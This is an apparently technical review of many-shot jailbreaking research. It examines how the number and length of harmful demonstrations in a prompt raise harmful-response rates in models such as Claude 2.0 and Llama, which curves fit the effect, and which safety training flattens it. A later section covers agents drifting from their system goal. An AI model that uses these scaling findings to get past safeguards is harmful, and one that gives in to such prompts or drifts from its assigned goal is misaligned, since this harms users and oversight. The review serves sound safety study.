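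The NLL of a long answer is harder to interpret because it depends on one exact wording. In the plots for prohibited requests, the NLL is between roughly 400 and 560 for 1 to 64 examples, although at 64 examples Claude 2.0 already gave harmful answers to 14 to 37% of the requests.

The NLL of a long answer is the sum of two parts: the NLL of starting to comply and the NLL of the particular wording after that. If a model complies once in 250 tries, the first part is 5.5, so making it always comply would lower the total by only 5.5. In the plots, the total appears to fall by tens of units. The first part may be several times larger for some questions than for others, but it is still unlikely to account for most of such a fall.

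The rest is probably learned style, including vocabulary, layout and length. The same helpful-only model wrote the demonstrations and the answers whose probability Anil and colleagues measured, so every demonstration also shows how that model phrases its answers. Their training experiments partly check this explanation, because before training, benign demonstrations also lowered the NLL of benign answers to benign questions, where the tested model had no refusal to overcome.

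The long answers also imply very small exponents. If the floor is zero, even a curve that dropped from 560 to 400 between 1 and 64 demonstrations would have an exponent of only 0.08, and doubling C would multiply the required count by nearly 6,000. The worked example, with an exponent of 0.5, is far steeper than anything the study shows for prohibited requests, unless the floor makes up most of the NLL.

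The judged rate is closer to what people worry about, but it depends on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used two methods to score the same kind of attack, which used languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when they searched the answers for keywords and 2.7% of the time when a model judged them against a detailed scoring guide. Anil and colleagues' classifier is better than a keyword search, since it matched about 98% of 2,000 hand labels. But it separates refusals from potentially harmful answers, so its rates measure the model's willingness to answer more directly than the harm an answer could do.

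### Harmless tasks and a toy derivation

Anil and colleagues found similar curves when they tested the base version of Claude 2.0, before its training as an assistant, on six ordinary benchmarks, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. They take the resemblance as some evidence that harmful demonstrations work through the same mechanism as in-context learning in general. If so, blocking the effect of harmful demonstrations might also damage useful in-context learning.

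A shared mechanism is plausible, but similar curves are fairly weak evidence for it, because many gradual processes look straight on logarithmic axes over a limited range. More examples also don't always help with harmless tasks. *MachineLearningLM* (2025), a study of learning from tables of data, reports that raising the number of examples from 8 to 512 improved the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by only about 1.8%, and that its accuracy declined after 64 examples. GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7%. Accuracy can stay flat while NLL falls, so these results don't contradict the power law, but they limit what it implies about performance.

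To explain the shape, Anil and colleagues derived a power law from a toy model of attention. In the toy model, a single attention head carries information from the demonstrations to the final question. Let vᵢ be the vector that the head would pass on from demonstration i alone. The head divides its attention evenly, so it passes on the average:

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

With random demonstrations, this average differs from its long-run value v by an amount that typically shrinks as 1/√n. The remaining layers turn hₙ into a probability of success, f(hₙ). In one dimension, the standard approximation near v is

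f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)(hₙ − v) + ½ f″(v)(hₙ − v)²

The middle term is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages out over many prompts, leaving the squared term, whose average shrinks as 1/n. The mean probability of success therefore approaches its limit with an exponent of 1, and so does the NLL if the limiting probability is above zero.

In the first version of the study, Anil and colleagues stopped at the middle term and so derived different exponents: 1 for exact repetitions of the same item and 1/2 for varied demonstrations. The exponent of 1/2 describes a single prompt, which typically differs from the limit by about 1/√n, while the average over prompts differs from it by about 1/n. The revised exponent is the relevant one because the reported law concerns averages.

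Averaging alone does not explain why more demonstrations make harmful answers more likely. In this model, even one demonstration passes on the right vector on average, and further ones only reduce the noise around it. Whether success rises or falls toward its limit depends on the sign of f″. Anil and colleagues mention another source of a power law, in which the direction of change is fixed. The head also attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the demonstrations take a growing share of its attention as their number, n, increases. That share is n/(n + c), where c is the weight of the start marker relative to one demonstration. This is the Hill formula with h = 1, and it too approaches its limit with an exponent of 1.

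An exponent of 1 doesn't fit the long answers well. If an NLL fell from 500 to 450 over 64 demonstrations with that exponent, the floor would be about 449, and nearly 90% of the drop would come within the first eight demonstrations. That curve would bend sharply on logarithmic axes, but the reported curves look nearly straight. The derivation shows that attention can produce a power law, but Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms to future work.

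### What moved the intercept and the exponent

For safety, a higher intercept means that it takes more demonstrations to produce the same behavior, while an exponent of zero would mean that no number of demonstrations has any effect.

On the insult task, Anil and colleagues swapped the labels for user and assistant, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These formatting changes moved the line's intercept substantially but left its slope about the same.

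Anil and colleagues fitted a power law to each of five sizes of Claude 2.0 and found higher exponents, and so steeper lines on logarithmic axes, for the larger models. But in an appendix on an older family of models, they describe two harmless benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, with a formula in which size changes only the floor, not the exponent. That formula failed on the psychopathy questions, so size may affect the exponent on some tasks and not on others. A lower floor also makes a line steeper on logarithmic axes, so its effect is easy to confuse with that of a higher exponent.

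Ordinary safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept without reducing the exponent. Anil and colleagues write in the text that training increases the intercept, but a figure caption says the intercept decreases. The plots match the text, since the NLL of the harmful answers goes up during training. The caption would be right for log-probability, which is NLL with the sign reversed.

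They then trained models specifically to resist the attack. The training prompts contained up to ten demonstrations followed by a benign answer, and the tests used up to 30. Supervised training again raised the intercept and left the exponent largely unchanged, and reinforcement learning on similar prompts had the same effect. They concluded that such training increases the number of demonstrations needed to produce the behavior but doesn't prevent it when the context is long enough.

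The delay could still be very long. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, raising C by 10% multiplies the number of examples required by almost seven. That may be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, as Anil and colleagues concede.

It is less clear how firmly the paper established that the exponent stayed the same. It included no table of fitted exponents and no error bars, on the grounds that trends across several datasets were more informative than precise numbers on one. With K at zero, NLL falls 13% between 1 and 30 demonstrations if the exponent is 0.04 and 10% if it is 0.03, so cutting the exponent by a quarter would change the plotted line only slightly.

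The rise in the intercept is also ambiguous, because reinforcement learning changes a model's style as well as its willingness to refuse. Training can make a model more confident in its preferred wording, which raises the NLL of text written by others. Anil and colleagues tested part of this explanation by adjusting the softmax temperature, which controls how even the model's probabilities are. The best setting lowered the intercept by much less than training had raised it. However, reinforcement learning against the attack also raised the NLL of benign answers, which they attribute to a mismatch between the trained model's style and the test answers. The same mismatch could account for some of the rise on harmful answers.

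### The 2025 replication

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* supports the finding that NLL falls as the number of demonstrations rises, but not that training leaves the slope unchanged. Its authors are Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who also worked on the original study. They used Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 final questions and up to 48 demonstrations. They averaged the NLL per token rather than summing it over the whole answer, so that long answers would not have large values merely because of their length.

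They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the average NLL. Their published intercepts and endpoints are consistent with slopes measured per doubling of the number of examples. On the insult task, the slope was −0.013, so each doubling lowered the NLL by about 1% if they used natural logarithms and 3% if they used base ten. The corresponding exponents are about 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. Both values agree with the very shallow lines that Anil and colleagues' plots imply for long answers.

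The behavior changed far more than the NLL did. Two judge models found that Llama insulted the user in 2% of its answers with no demonstrations, 42% with 4, and 96 to 97% with 48. Between 4 and 48 demonstrations, the fitted NLL fell by only 5 to 10%. The exponent can therefore be tiny even when behavior changes almost completely, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous a given number of demonstrations is.

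Ackerman and Panickssery then trained the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were ordinary conversations, and others showed the assistant returning to proper behavior after many bad demonstrations. Half of the latter replaced the standard labels for user and assistant with random ones. These are the slopes for test prompts with random labels, before and after training:

| Demonstrations | Source used in training? | Slope before | Slope after |
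|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | Yes | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | No | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | No | −0.007 | 0.001 |
| Insults | Yes | −0.013 | 0.005 |

On three of the four sets, the downward slope disappeared, and the NLL rose slightly with more demonstrations. On the first set, the slope became shallower but remained clearly negative. With standard labels, training also flattened the slope on insults from −0.013 to 0.001. The judges rated at most 4% of the trained model's answers inappropriate in tests with standard labels and the maximum number of demonstrations.

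*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* attributes the difference from the earlier result to the random labels in the training data. Another possible reason is the range of counts. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so their test required the model to generalize to longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 to 49 demonstrations of harmful answers and 8 to 65 insults, then tested on no more than 48. Their experiment shows that training can flatten the line over the range of counts it covers. The model may have learned to resist only prompts of familiar lengths, and 500 demonstrations could still jailbreak it.

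The training did not impair in-context learning on a harmless task, labeling the digits of a sequence as even or odd. So even if the two kinds of learning share some mechanisms, training can suppress one without noticeably damaging the other, at least in a small model on one simple task.

The replication also shows that behavior is hard to predict from NLL. For the first set of harmful requests, it estimated that harmful answers begin at a per-token NLL of about 1.0, which the trained model would reach at roughly 256 demonstrations. Starting from the trained model's NLL at 48 demonstrations, the published uncertainty in the slope alone gives a range of about 240 to 480. The threshold doesn't hold for other tasks. On insults with random labels, the original model's NLL was still well above 1.0 at 48 demonstrations, yet the judges rated more than half of its answers as insulting.

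### Evidence from newer models

Experiments on models from 2026, such as those by Zhang and colleagues and by Dai and Patel, mostly record judged rates. These rates can show that demonstrations still influence the models, but they can't directly test a formula for the NLL of fixed answers. The direct evidence for the power law therefore comes mainly from models released in 2023 and 2024.

The newer rates also don't show whether models have become easier or harder to influence with demonstrations. GPT-5.4's rate after 12 demonstrations was far above Claude 2.0's after 16, but the two are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues used adversarially worded questions.

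## Other curves that fit the same data

Several formulas besides the power law produce curves that fall and then level off. The curves can lie very close together over the range of counts in these experiments, but they differ in how much evidence they imply each demonstration adds. In one account every demonstration adds the same amount, while in others each adds less than the one before.

### A law derived from Bayes' rule

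Arora and colleagues treat demonstrations as evidence about the task and express this as a formula. The simplest version has two tasks, a target task such as answering harmful requests and an alternative such as refusing them. Before any demonstration, the model assigns a prior probability ρ⁺ to the target task and ρ⁻ to the alternative. An example of the target behavior has probability P⁺ under the target task and a lower probability P⁻ under the alternative.

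By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds of the target task by P⁺/P⁻. After n examples, the odds are

(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) × (P⁺/P⁻)ⁿ

If w is the probability that corresponds to these odds, the next answer shows the behavior with probability

p = w P⁺ + (1 − w) P⁻

Writing out w gives the law in its published form:

p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(κn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(κn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(κn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(κn)]

The one addition is κ, the efficiency coefficient (K in the original, a letter that also stands for the power law's floor). A real demonstration has many tokens and may carry more or less information than one ideal observation. A κ of 0.05 means that twenty demonstrations carry as much information as one ideal observation.

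For example, with a prior of 0.001, P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, the behavior has a probability of 1.1% with no demonstrations, 3.5% with 16, 43% with 32 and 80% with 64. The probability always stays between P⁻ and P⁺. Each demonstration adds κ log(P⁺/P⁻), about 0.22, to the log-odds of the target task. Under this law, demonstrations are therefore equal units of dose, which the tests by Zhang and colleagues seemed to contradict.

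Safety training that lowers the prior in the Bayesian law adds a fixed number of demonstrations to the total needed, whereas training that raises the intercept in the power law multiplies that total. In the example, cutting the prior a hundredfold would delay the halfway point by only 21 demonstrations.

Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. They found that training lowered the priors for harmful behavior, but enough demonstrations still produced it. They take this as further evidence that such training changes only the priors, not the model's knowledge of each task. Their fitted values don't fully support that conclusion. For harmful requests, P⁺ was 0.85 in the base model and 0.39 in the trained one. For the three personality traits, the efficiency coefficient was 2.4 to 4.2 times higher in the base model.

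These values also need caution because one curve can't always separate the parameters. Floors of 0.001 and 0.00001 both look like zero on a graph. But with a ceiling near 1, choosing the lower floor reduces the estimated κ by 40%, because each ideal observation then carries more evidence.

### How well each curve fits

Arora and colleagues compared their law with the power law and two other formulas for NLL:

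- bounded power law: NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K
- logistic curve in log n: NLL = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + K

The bounded law comes from Anil and colleagues. In both formulas, n_c sets roughly where the curve begins to fall. Both give a finite NLL, C + K, at zero demonstrations and become a power law far above n_c, so they differ from the original mainly at low counts.

The Bayesian law differs from a power law at high counts. Suppose its ceiling is 1, and the NLL falls from 0.1 at 32 demonstrations to 0.01 at 64. A power law without a floor divides the NLL by ten again at the next doubling, which gives 0.001 at 128. The Bayesian law divides it by about ten for every 32 further demonstrations, which gives about 0.0001 at 128. This tenfold difference would be clear on a graph of NLL with logarithmic axes, but in probabilities it is the difference between 99.90% and 99.99%.

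The comparison covered seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The six datasets comprised two reasoning benchmarks, three sets of personality questions and a set of harmful requests. For the harmful requests, the researchers measured the probability of a fixed opening phrase that signals compliance, which avoids much of the trouble with long answers. They also trained small models on synthetic text. The table gives the typical error of each formula as a fraction of the average probability:

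| Curve | Seven real models, whole curve | Synthetic data, whole curve | Synthetic data, forecast from first 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.1599 | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian | 0.1628 | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Bounded power | 0.1637 | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Power | 0.1675 | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |

On the real models, most of the differences are not statistically significant, though the logistic curve's advantage over the Bayesian law is. The ranking also depends heavily on one of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, Gemma 7B on harmful requests, where the error was 0.42 for the logistic and Bayesian curves, 0.58 for the bounded power law and 0.63 for the power law. Without that combination, the logistic curve and the bounded power law would tie for first, and the Bayesian law and the power law would nearly tie for last.

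Every formula fits the harmful requests badly, so they have a large influence on the averages. For Gemma 2B the errors were about 1.2, so the typical miss was larger than the average probability. On the personality questions, the four Llama models had errors of only about 0.01 to 0.07, and the bounded law had a lower error than the plain power law in all twelve combinations. This suggests that the flat start is real, but the bounded law has an extra parameter and could hardly do worse on the data used to fit it. Anil and colleagues have the same reservation about their own bounded fits and say that the precise form of the curve is not settled.

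Arora and colleagues go further and argue that the toy model of attention behind the original power law can't describe the real mechanism, because curves that level off at both ends fit better. Their argument applies to the version in which attention averages over demonstrations, but not to the version in which demonstrations compete with a marker at the start of the text, because that version gives a finite value with zero demonstrations.

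A formula can fit the same data better than its rivals on one error measure and worse on another. Arora and colleagues wrote the three rival curves as formulas for NLL but calculated errors on raw probabilities. If a behavior has a probability of 0.001 and a formula predicts 0.01, the error is only 0.009 in probability but 2.3 in NLL. Their comparison therefore mostly tests the middle of the curve, where the behavior becomes common. The graphs by Anil and colleagues give more weight to the ends, including the region close to certainty where the Bayesian law and the power law diverge.

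### The forecasting test

Forecasting is a harder test than fitting, because a flexible curve can follow known points and still go wrong beyond them. The researchers trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture to continue synthetic text from five hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that generate sequences of symbols. They then fitted each formula to the first 5% of the curve and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian law had the lowest error, at 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

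The Bayesian law's win has limits. When the researchers used only the first 10% of the curve, the power law had a slightly lower average error, and at 20% and 50% all four formulas were close. The data also suited the Bayesian law, which describes a learner working out which of several sources produced a text, because the training text really did come from five sources. In the law's favor, its fitted priors were roughly equal, matching the sources' equal shares of the training text.

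The number of parameters may explain much of the ranking. With five sources, the power law has 15 parameters, the winning Bayesian version 16, and the bounded and logistic curves 20 each. The full Bayesian law has 31 parameters and had the worst forecasting error, 0.182. The winning version has fewer because it forces many of the per-example probabilities to be equal. Both versions assume Bayesian learning, so that assumption alone can't explain why the winning version did best.

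### Evidence that grows more slowly than the count

Bigelow and colleagues keep the idea of accumulating evidence but drop the assumption that each demonstration adds the same amount. Besides the number of demonstrations, they vary the strength of activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations directly while it runs. They recorded activations for answers that matched a personality trait and for answers that did not, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added a multiple m of this difference to the activations in one layer. A positive m pushes the model toward the trait and a negative m pushes it away.

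Their formula for N demonstrations is

log-odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

and the probability of an answer that matches the trait is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). The constant b is the starting point, a the strength of steering, γ the strength of the demonstrations, and α the rate at which extra demonstrations lose force. With α = 0, evidence grows in proportion to the count, as in the Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues. With α = 0.5, it grows with the square root, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many demonstrations. (An earlier equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make demonstrations reduce the behavior.)

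Take b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, without steering. The last column starts from b = −8, as for a model with stronger initial resistance:

| Demonstrations | Log-odds, b = −4 | Probability, b = −4 | Probability, b = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | −2.4 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| 16 | −0.8 | 31% | 0.8% |
| 25 | 0 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 2.4 | 92% | 17% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 98% | 50% |

The halfway point is where the log-odds are zero. Starting from −4, 0.8√N must equal 4, which gives 25 demonstrations. Starting from −8, 0.8√N must equal 8, which gives 100. Doubling the initial resistance therefore quadruples the number of demonstrations needed.

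In the main experiment, Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on five personality traits. For each trait, they used 25 example counts from 0 to 128, with 100 random contexts per count, and fitted the four parameters to results at 29 steering strengths. They repeatedly left out two or three neighboring strengths and predicted the missing results. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measurements. For the halfway point, the count at which the behavior becomes more likely than not, the correlation was 0.97. The overall correlation was 0.97 or 0.98 for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, but the halfway-point correlation for Qwen was 0.91.

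These are good predictions, but they test how the fit accounts for steering more than they test the shape of the curve in N. The held-out data came from new steering strengths, and the fitting data already covered every count from 0 to 128 at other strengths. Correlation is also a weak test when many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, since any S-shaped curve with roughly the right midpoint will give a high correlation.

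The results also don't independently confirm the power law, because the formula assumes it. Bigelow and colleagues took the term γN^(1−α) from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which used it to describe how much a network learns from N training updates. If the reducible loss at step n is A/n^α, its sum over N steps is roughly A N^(1−α)/(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues applied this sum to demonstrations, citing power laws reported for in-context learning.

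The final formula doesn't reproduce the power law it was derived from. When a behavior is nearly certain, its NLL is about e^(−log-odds). In the example, the NLL falls from 0.018 at 100 demonstrations to 0.000006 at 400. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 would only halve it. For the NLL to follow a power law at high counts, the log-odds would have to rise in proportion to log N, as in the regression that Dai and Patel used. The formula may still describe the transition well, but its derivation is a weak reason to prefer it.

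### Converting one manipulation into another

Steering and demonstrations add up on the same scale, so the formula gives the number of demonstrations that one unit of steering replaces. With a = 1, one unit of steering moves the starting point in the example from −4 to −3, which lowers the halfway point from 25 demonstrations to about 14 and so replaces about 11. For the model that starts at −8, the same unit lowers the halfway point from 100 to about 77 and replaces about 23.

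The rate also depends on how many demonstrations the prompt already contains. With no demonstrations in the prompt, one unit of steering has the same effect as adding 1.6. With 16 already there, it matches about 12 more, and with 64, about 22 more. Later demonstrations add less, so it takes more of them to match the same amount of steering.

If evidence grew differently, the exchange rate would behave differently:

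| Log-odds rise with | NLL near certainty | One unit of steering is worth |
|---|---|---|
| N | falls exponentially | the same number of demonstrations everywhere |
| N^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1 | falls faster than a power law but slower than exponentially | more demonstrations, the more the prompt already has |
| log N | follows a power law | the same percentage increase in demonstrations everywhere |

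Researchers could use this to compare the curves by measuring whether each step of steering shifts the halfway point by a constant number of examples, by a constant factor or by something in between. Measurement theorists call the general approach conjoint measurement. When two factors add up on some common scale, equal steps of one can calibrate the other, even if neither has a natural unit of strength. Researchers could then use steering to measure the strength of demonstrations, instead of relying on the number of demonstrations as the unit.

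Steering strength can be converted into a number of in-context examples only over a limited range. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering had regular effects up to a strength of about 3 in either direction for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only up to about 1.5 for two traits related to moral nihilism. With much stronger steering, the answers drifted toward an even split between yes and no, even after many demonstrations. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. An exchange rate measured for one model, behavior and steering method therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

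### How averaging can produce a power law

All these formulas describe averages, and an average can follow a curve that none of its parts follows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) shows this for repeated attempts at a task. If a model succeeds on a problem with probability p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Yet earlier studies had found that for whole benchmarks, the negative logarithm of the average success rate followed a power law in k.

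This happens because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing every time is then 1/(k + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. Easy problems soon stop contributing to the failures, leaving harder and harder ones, so the average falls more slowly than the failure rate on any single problem. In general, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average follows a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows such a law only if the problems have this kind of spread.

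Their data agreed with the theory. For each of the 128 mathematical problems and 159 harmful requests they examined, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially. Llama 3 8B lacked the group of very resistant requests that a power law requires, and its average did not follow one. Even for repeated attempts, the law may be only approximate, since Biroli (2026) found in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent drifts as attempts accumulate.

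The same could happen with demonstrations. Suppose the NLL on each question falls as e^(−rn) after n demonstrations, where the rate r varies between questions and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average NLL is then (1 − e^(−n))/n, which is very close to 1/n after the first few demonstrations. Each question would follow an exponential curve, as the Bayesian law predicts near a ceiling of 1, but the average would follow a power law with an exponent of 1. The straight lines that Anil and colleagues found for personality questions are therefore compatible with a Bayesian learner, if r varies between questions in a suitable way.

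Averaging also complicates the test for equal units. Suppose a test has two equally common kinds of question, both starting at log-odds of −4. Each demonstration adds 0.4 to the log-odds on one kind and 0.04 on the other. The average probability rises from 1.8% with no demonstrations to 51% with 20 and 75% with 100. Converted back to log-odds, the average gains 4.0 over the first 20 demonstrations but only 1.1 over the next 80. Averaging makes the later demonstrations look much weaker, even though each adds as much to the log-odds on a given question as the earlier ones did. This could explain some of the unevenness that Zhang and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4 and part of the α in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues.

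Nobody seems to have tested this explanation for demonstration counts. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the many-shot study, on which Schaeffer also worked, but analyze only repeated attempts. Anil and colleagues averaged over questions before plotting, Arora and colleagues fitted their curves to whole datasets, and Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula fits averages better than raw data. Independent attempts must produce an exponential curve for each problem, but successive demonstrations in one prompt could produce other curves.

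A direct test would use yes/no questions and measure a separate curve for each one, averaged over many random sets of demonstrations. If aggregation produces the power law, the separate curves should bend on logarithmic axes while their average stays straight. The exponent should also change with the mix of questions, even for the same model, which would mean that part of what now looks like a model's speed of learning is a property of the benchmark.

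### What a sharp rise says about a threshold

Bigelow and colleagues describe the change in behavior as sudden and warn that a model could change dramatically once the context passes some threshold. The warning is reasonable, because a developer who finds little harm with 4 demonstrations could badly underestimate the harm with 64. But in the paper's formula the log-odds rise smoothly, without a jump, and the halfway point is where they pass zero. In the example with a halfway point of 25, one more demonstration at that point raises the probability of the behavior by about two percentage points.

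How sharp a rise looks also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. In the tests by Anil and colleagues, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful responses to deceptive requests is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply when plotted on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the curve is steepest between 16 and 32 demonstrations, at 0.8 points per demonstration, and slows to 0.2 points per demonstration between 64 and 128.

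The way a model picks its answers can also create a step. If it always gives the most likely answer, its answer to a yes/no question flips from "no" to "yes" when the probability of "yes" passes 50%, even if a single demonstration raised that probability only from 49% to 51%. If the model samples its answers, the same change would be hard to notice.

The average can rise gradually even if each question has an abrupt threshold, because the thresholds can fall at different counts, such as 10 demonstrations for one question and 90 for another. A steep rise in the average shows that many questions change over a similar range of counts, but each question may still change gradually within that range.

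The average rate cannot provide evidence of a threshold inside the model. One sign of a threshold would be a jump in the log-odds of a single question at a particular count, much larger than the changes at neighboring counts and repeated across random sets of demonstrations. Another would be a component that starts working only when a condition is met, like the repeated-label signal that Gao and Gao traced in small models. Two prompts with the same number of examples can fall on opposite sides of that threshold if only one repeats a label.

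## What else grows with the number of examples

These experiments plot behavior against the number of demonstrations, but other quantities rise with it. A prompt with 64 demonstrations is longer than one with 16. It puts more text between the opening instructions and the final question, repeats the question-and-answer format more often, covers more topics, and is more likely to include an example with an unusually strong effect. Any of these could produce a rising curve even if the number of demonstrations itself made no difference.

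### Total length

Length is the hardest of these to separate from count, because the two are proportional when all demonstrations are equally long. Suppose the NLL follows a power law in the total number of tokens T, and each demonstration has L tokens. Then T = nL, and

C T^(−α) = (C L^(−α)) n^(−α)

The exponent is the same whether the horizontal axis shows tokens or demonstrations, so a fitted exponent cannot show which of them matters. If the prompt also contains T₀ tokens of instructions and final question, then T = T₀ + nL, and the same law becomes

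C T^(−α) = (C T₀^(−α)) (1 + n/n_c)^(−α), with n_c = T₀/L

This has the form of the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues tried for counts, so its flat start could come from the text in the prompt before any demonstration.

Prompts with the same number of examples can also differ greatly in length. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), a study of demonstrations that include worked reasoning, notes that one worked geometry problem can be about 30 times as long as an example from a standard set of short banking queries. The study used at most 128 demonstrations, partly for this reason.

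Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate length from count by varying the length of the demonstrations. They built three sets of harmful demonstrations, with about 1,000, 250 and 64 tokens per demonstration, and used up to 128,000 tokens of each. They concluded that total length predicted the harmful-response rate better than the number of demonstrations did, and that harmless text could have similar effects. These are their results for Llama 3.1 70B, with the number of demonstrations in brackets:

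| Total tokens (approximate) | Long demonstrations | Medium demonstrations | Short demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6% (8) | 2% (32) | 68% (128) |
| 32,000 | 2% (32) | 4% (128) | 23% (512) |
| 128,000 | 88% (128) | 85% (512) | 80% (2,048) |

The bottom row supports their conclusion, since a sixteenfold difference in count hardly changed the rate. Count alone is clearly a poor predictor, because 128 demonstrations gave 68%, 4% or 88% depending on their length. But total length does badly in the top row, where prompts of about 8,000 tokens gave anything from 2% to 68%. (The token totals for the short demonstrations are uncertain, because a summary table in the paper describes that set as 1,024 demonstrations of about 120 tokens.)

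The large jump near 128,000 tokens appeared in only two of the six main models. It also falls at the limit of the models' context windows, where their answers may become erratic. The judge mainly checked whether the model had refused or complied with the request, so it may have counted some confused answers as harmful.

The pattern also depended on the accompanying instruction. With an ordinary instruction, no model's rate exceeded 10% with up to 256 medium-length demonstrations. With instructions meant to weaken the model's safeguards, the rate often rose early and then fell. In one such condition, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 97% of the requests with no demonstrations, to none with 64, and to 97% with 512. The main tests of harmless text all used an instruction of this kind, so they don't show that length alone is enough.

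Other experiments found that harmful content was necessary. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with different mixtures of eight demonstrations. With two harmful and six benign demonstrations, each model's text-only rate stayed within about 4 points of its rate with no demonstrations. With eight harmful ones, it was 21 to 32 points higher than with none. However, the benign demonstrations were typically refusals, which may push a model toward refusing in a way that neutral text would not. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), GPT-5.4 never showed the harmful behavior in 50 attempts without harmful examples. It generally showed the behavior more often as the number of harmful examples rose, but the prompts also grew longer.

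These findings can be reconciled. Zhang and colleagues used short prompts, while Kim and colleagues' best evidence for length comes from prompts that nearly filled the context window. Content could matter more than length in short prompts, and length could matter more near the limit, at least in some models.

Longer prompts can raise one model's refusal rate and lower another's. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave harmful tasks to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, and padded the prompts with random tokens. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate had risen from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's had fallen from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only by about half according to the results section. In an experiment with harmful demonstrations, a rise in refusals would hide a dose effect, while a fall would look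 like one. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so the changes in refusal rate may have little to do with safety training.

### Choosing a filler

Replacing some demonstrations with filler controls for length, but the filler can have effects of its own. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information and the question in harmless problems. In one version, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but the information and the question stayed just as far apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%. Accuracy also fell when they used whitespace as filler and moved the information right next to the question. Larger commercial models generally lost less accuracy. With whitespace, GPT-4o lost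 at most 8.5 points on any of four tasks.

Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that masking is a poor control because it creates long position gaps that models don't encounter in training. On the main task, looking up a number stated in the context, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 96 to 99% of the questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, but only 48 to 54% with the same text masked. On a general-knowledge test, the same model scored 59.1% without filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace.

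In the look-up task, accuracy fell most when the context contained text that competed with the answer. When statements in the same form as the correct one filled the context, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Statements that gave a different number for the same item caused most of this drop.

The best filler therefore seems to be ordinary visible prose that resembles neither the demonstrations nor the final question. But most of the models Liu tested had at most 3 billion parameters, and text that doesn't affect how a model looks up a number may still affect whether it refuses a request. An experimenter should check the filler's effect by running prompts that contain only filler, at every length in the experiment.

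Even when prompt length is fixed, the number of separate items can affect performance on harmless tasks. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents in a prompt while keeping its total length and the position of the relevant text constant. Models did worse on the questions when there were more documents.

### Distance from the instructions

Developers usually put their instructions in a system message at the start of the prompt. Each added demonstration moves that message farther from the final question. If a model follows distant instructions less reliably, it will obey an instruction to refuse harmful requests less often as the number of demonstrations rises, and the harmful-response rate will go up regardless of their content.

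*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested a similar explanation in a simulated trading job. The system message told the agents to minimize emissions, but they first pursued profit for a period and then had to return to the original goal. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they tended to stick with it afterwards. The experimenters then replaced the profit period with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. With one exception, drift was much lower than with the real history and increased only slightly with length.

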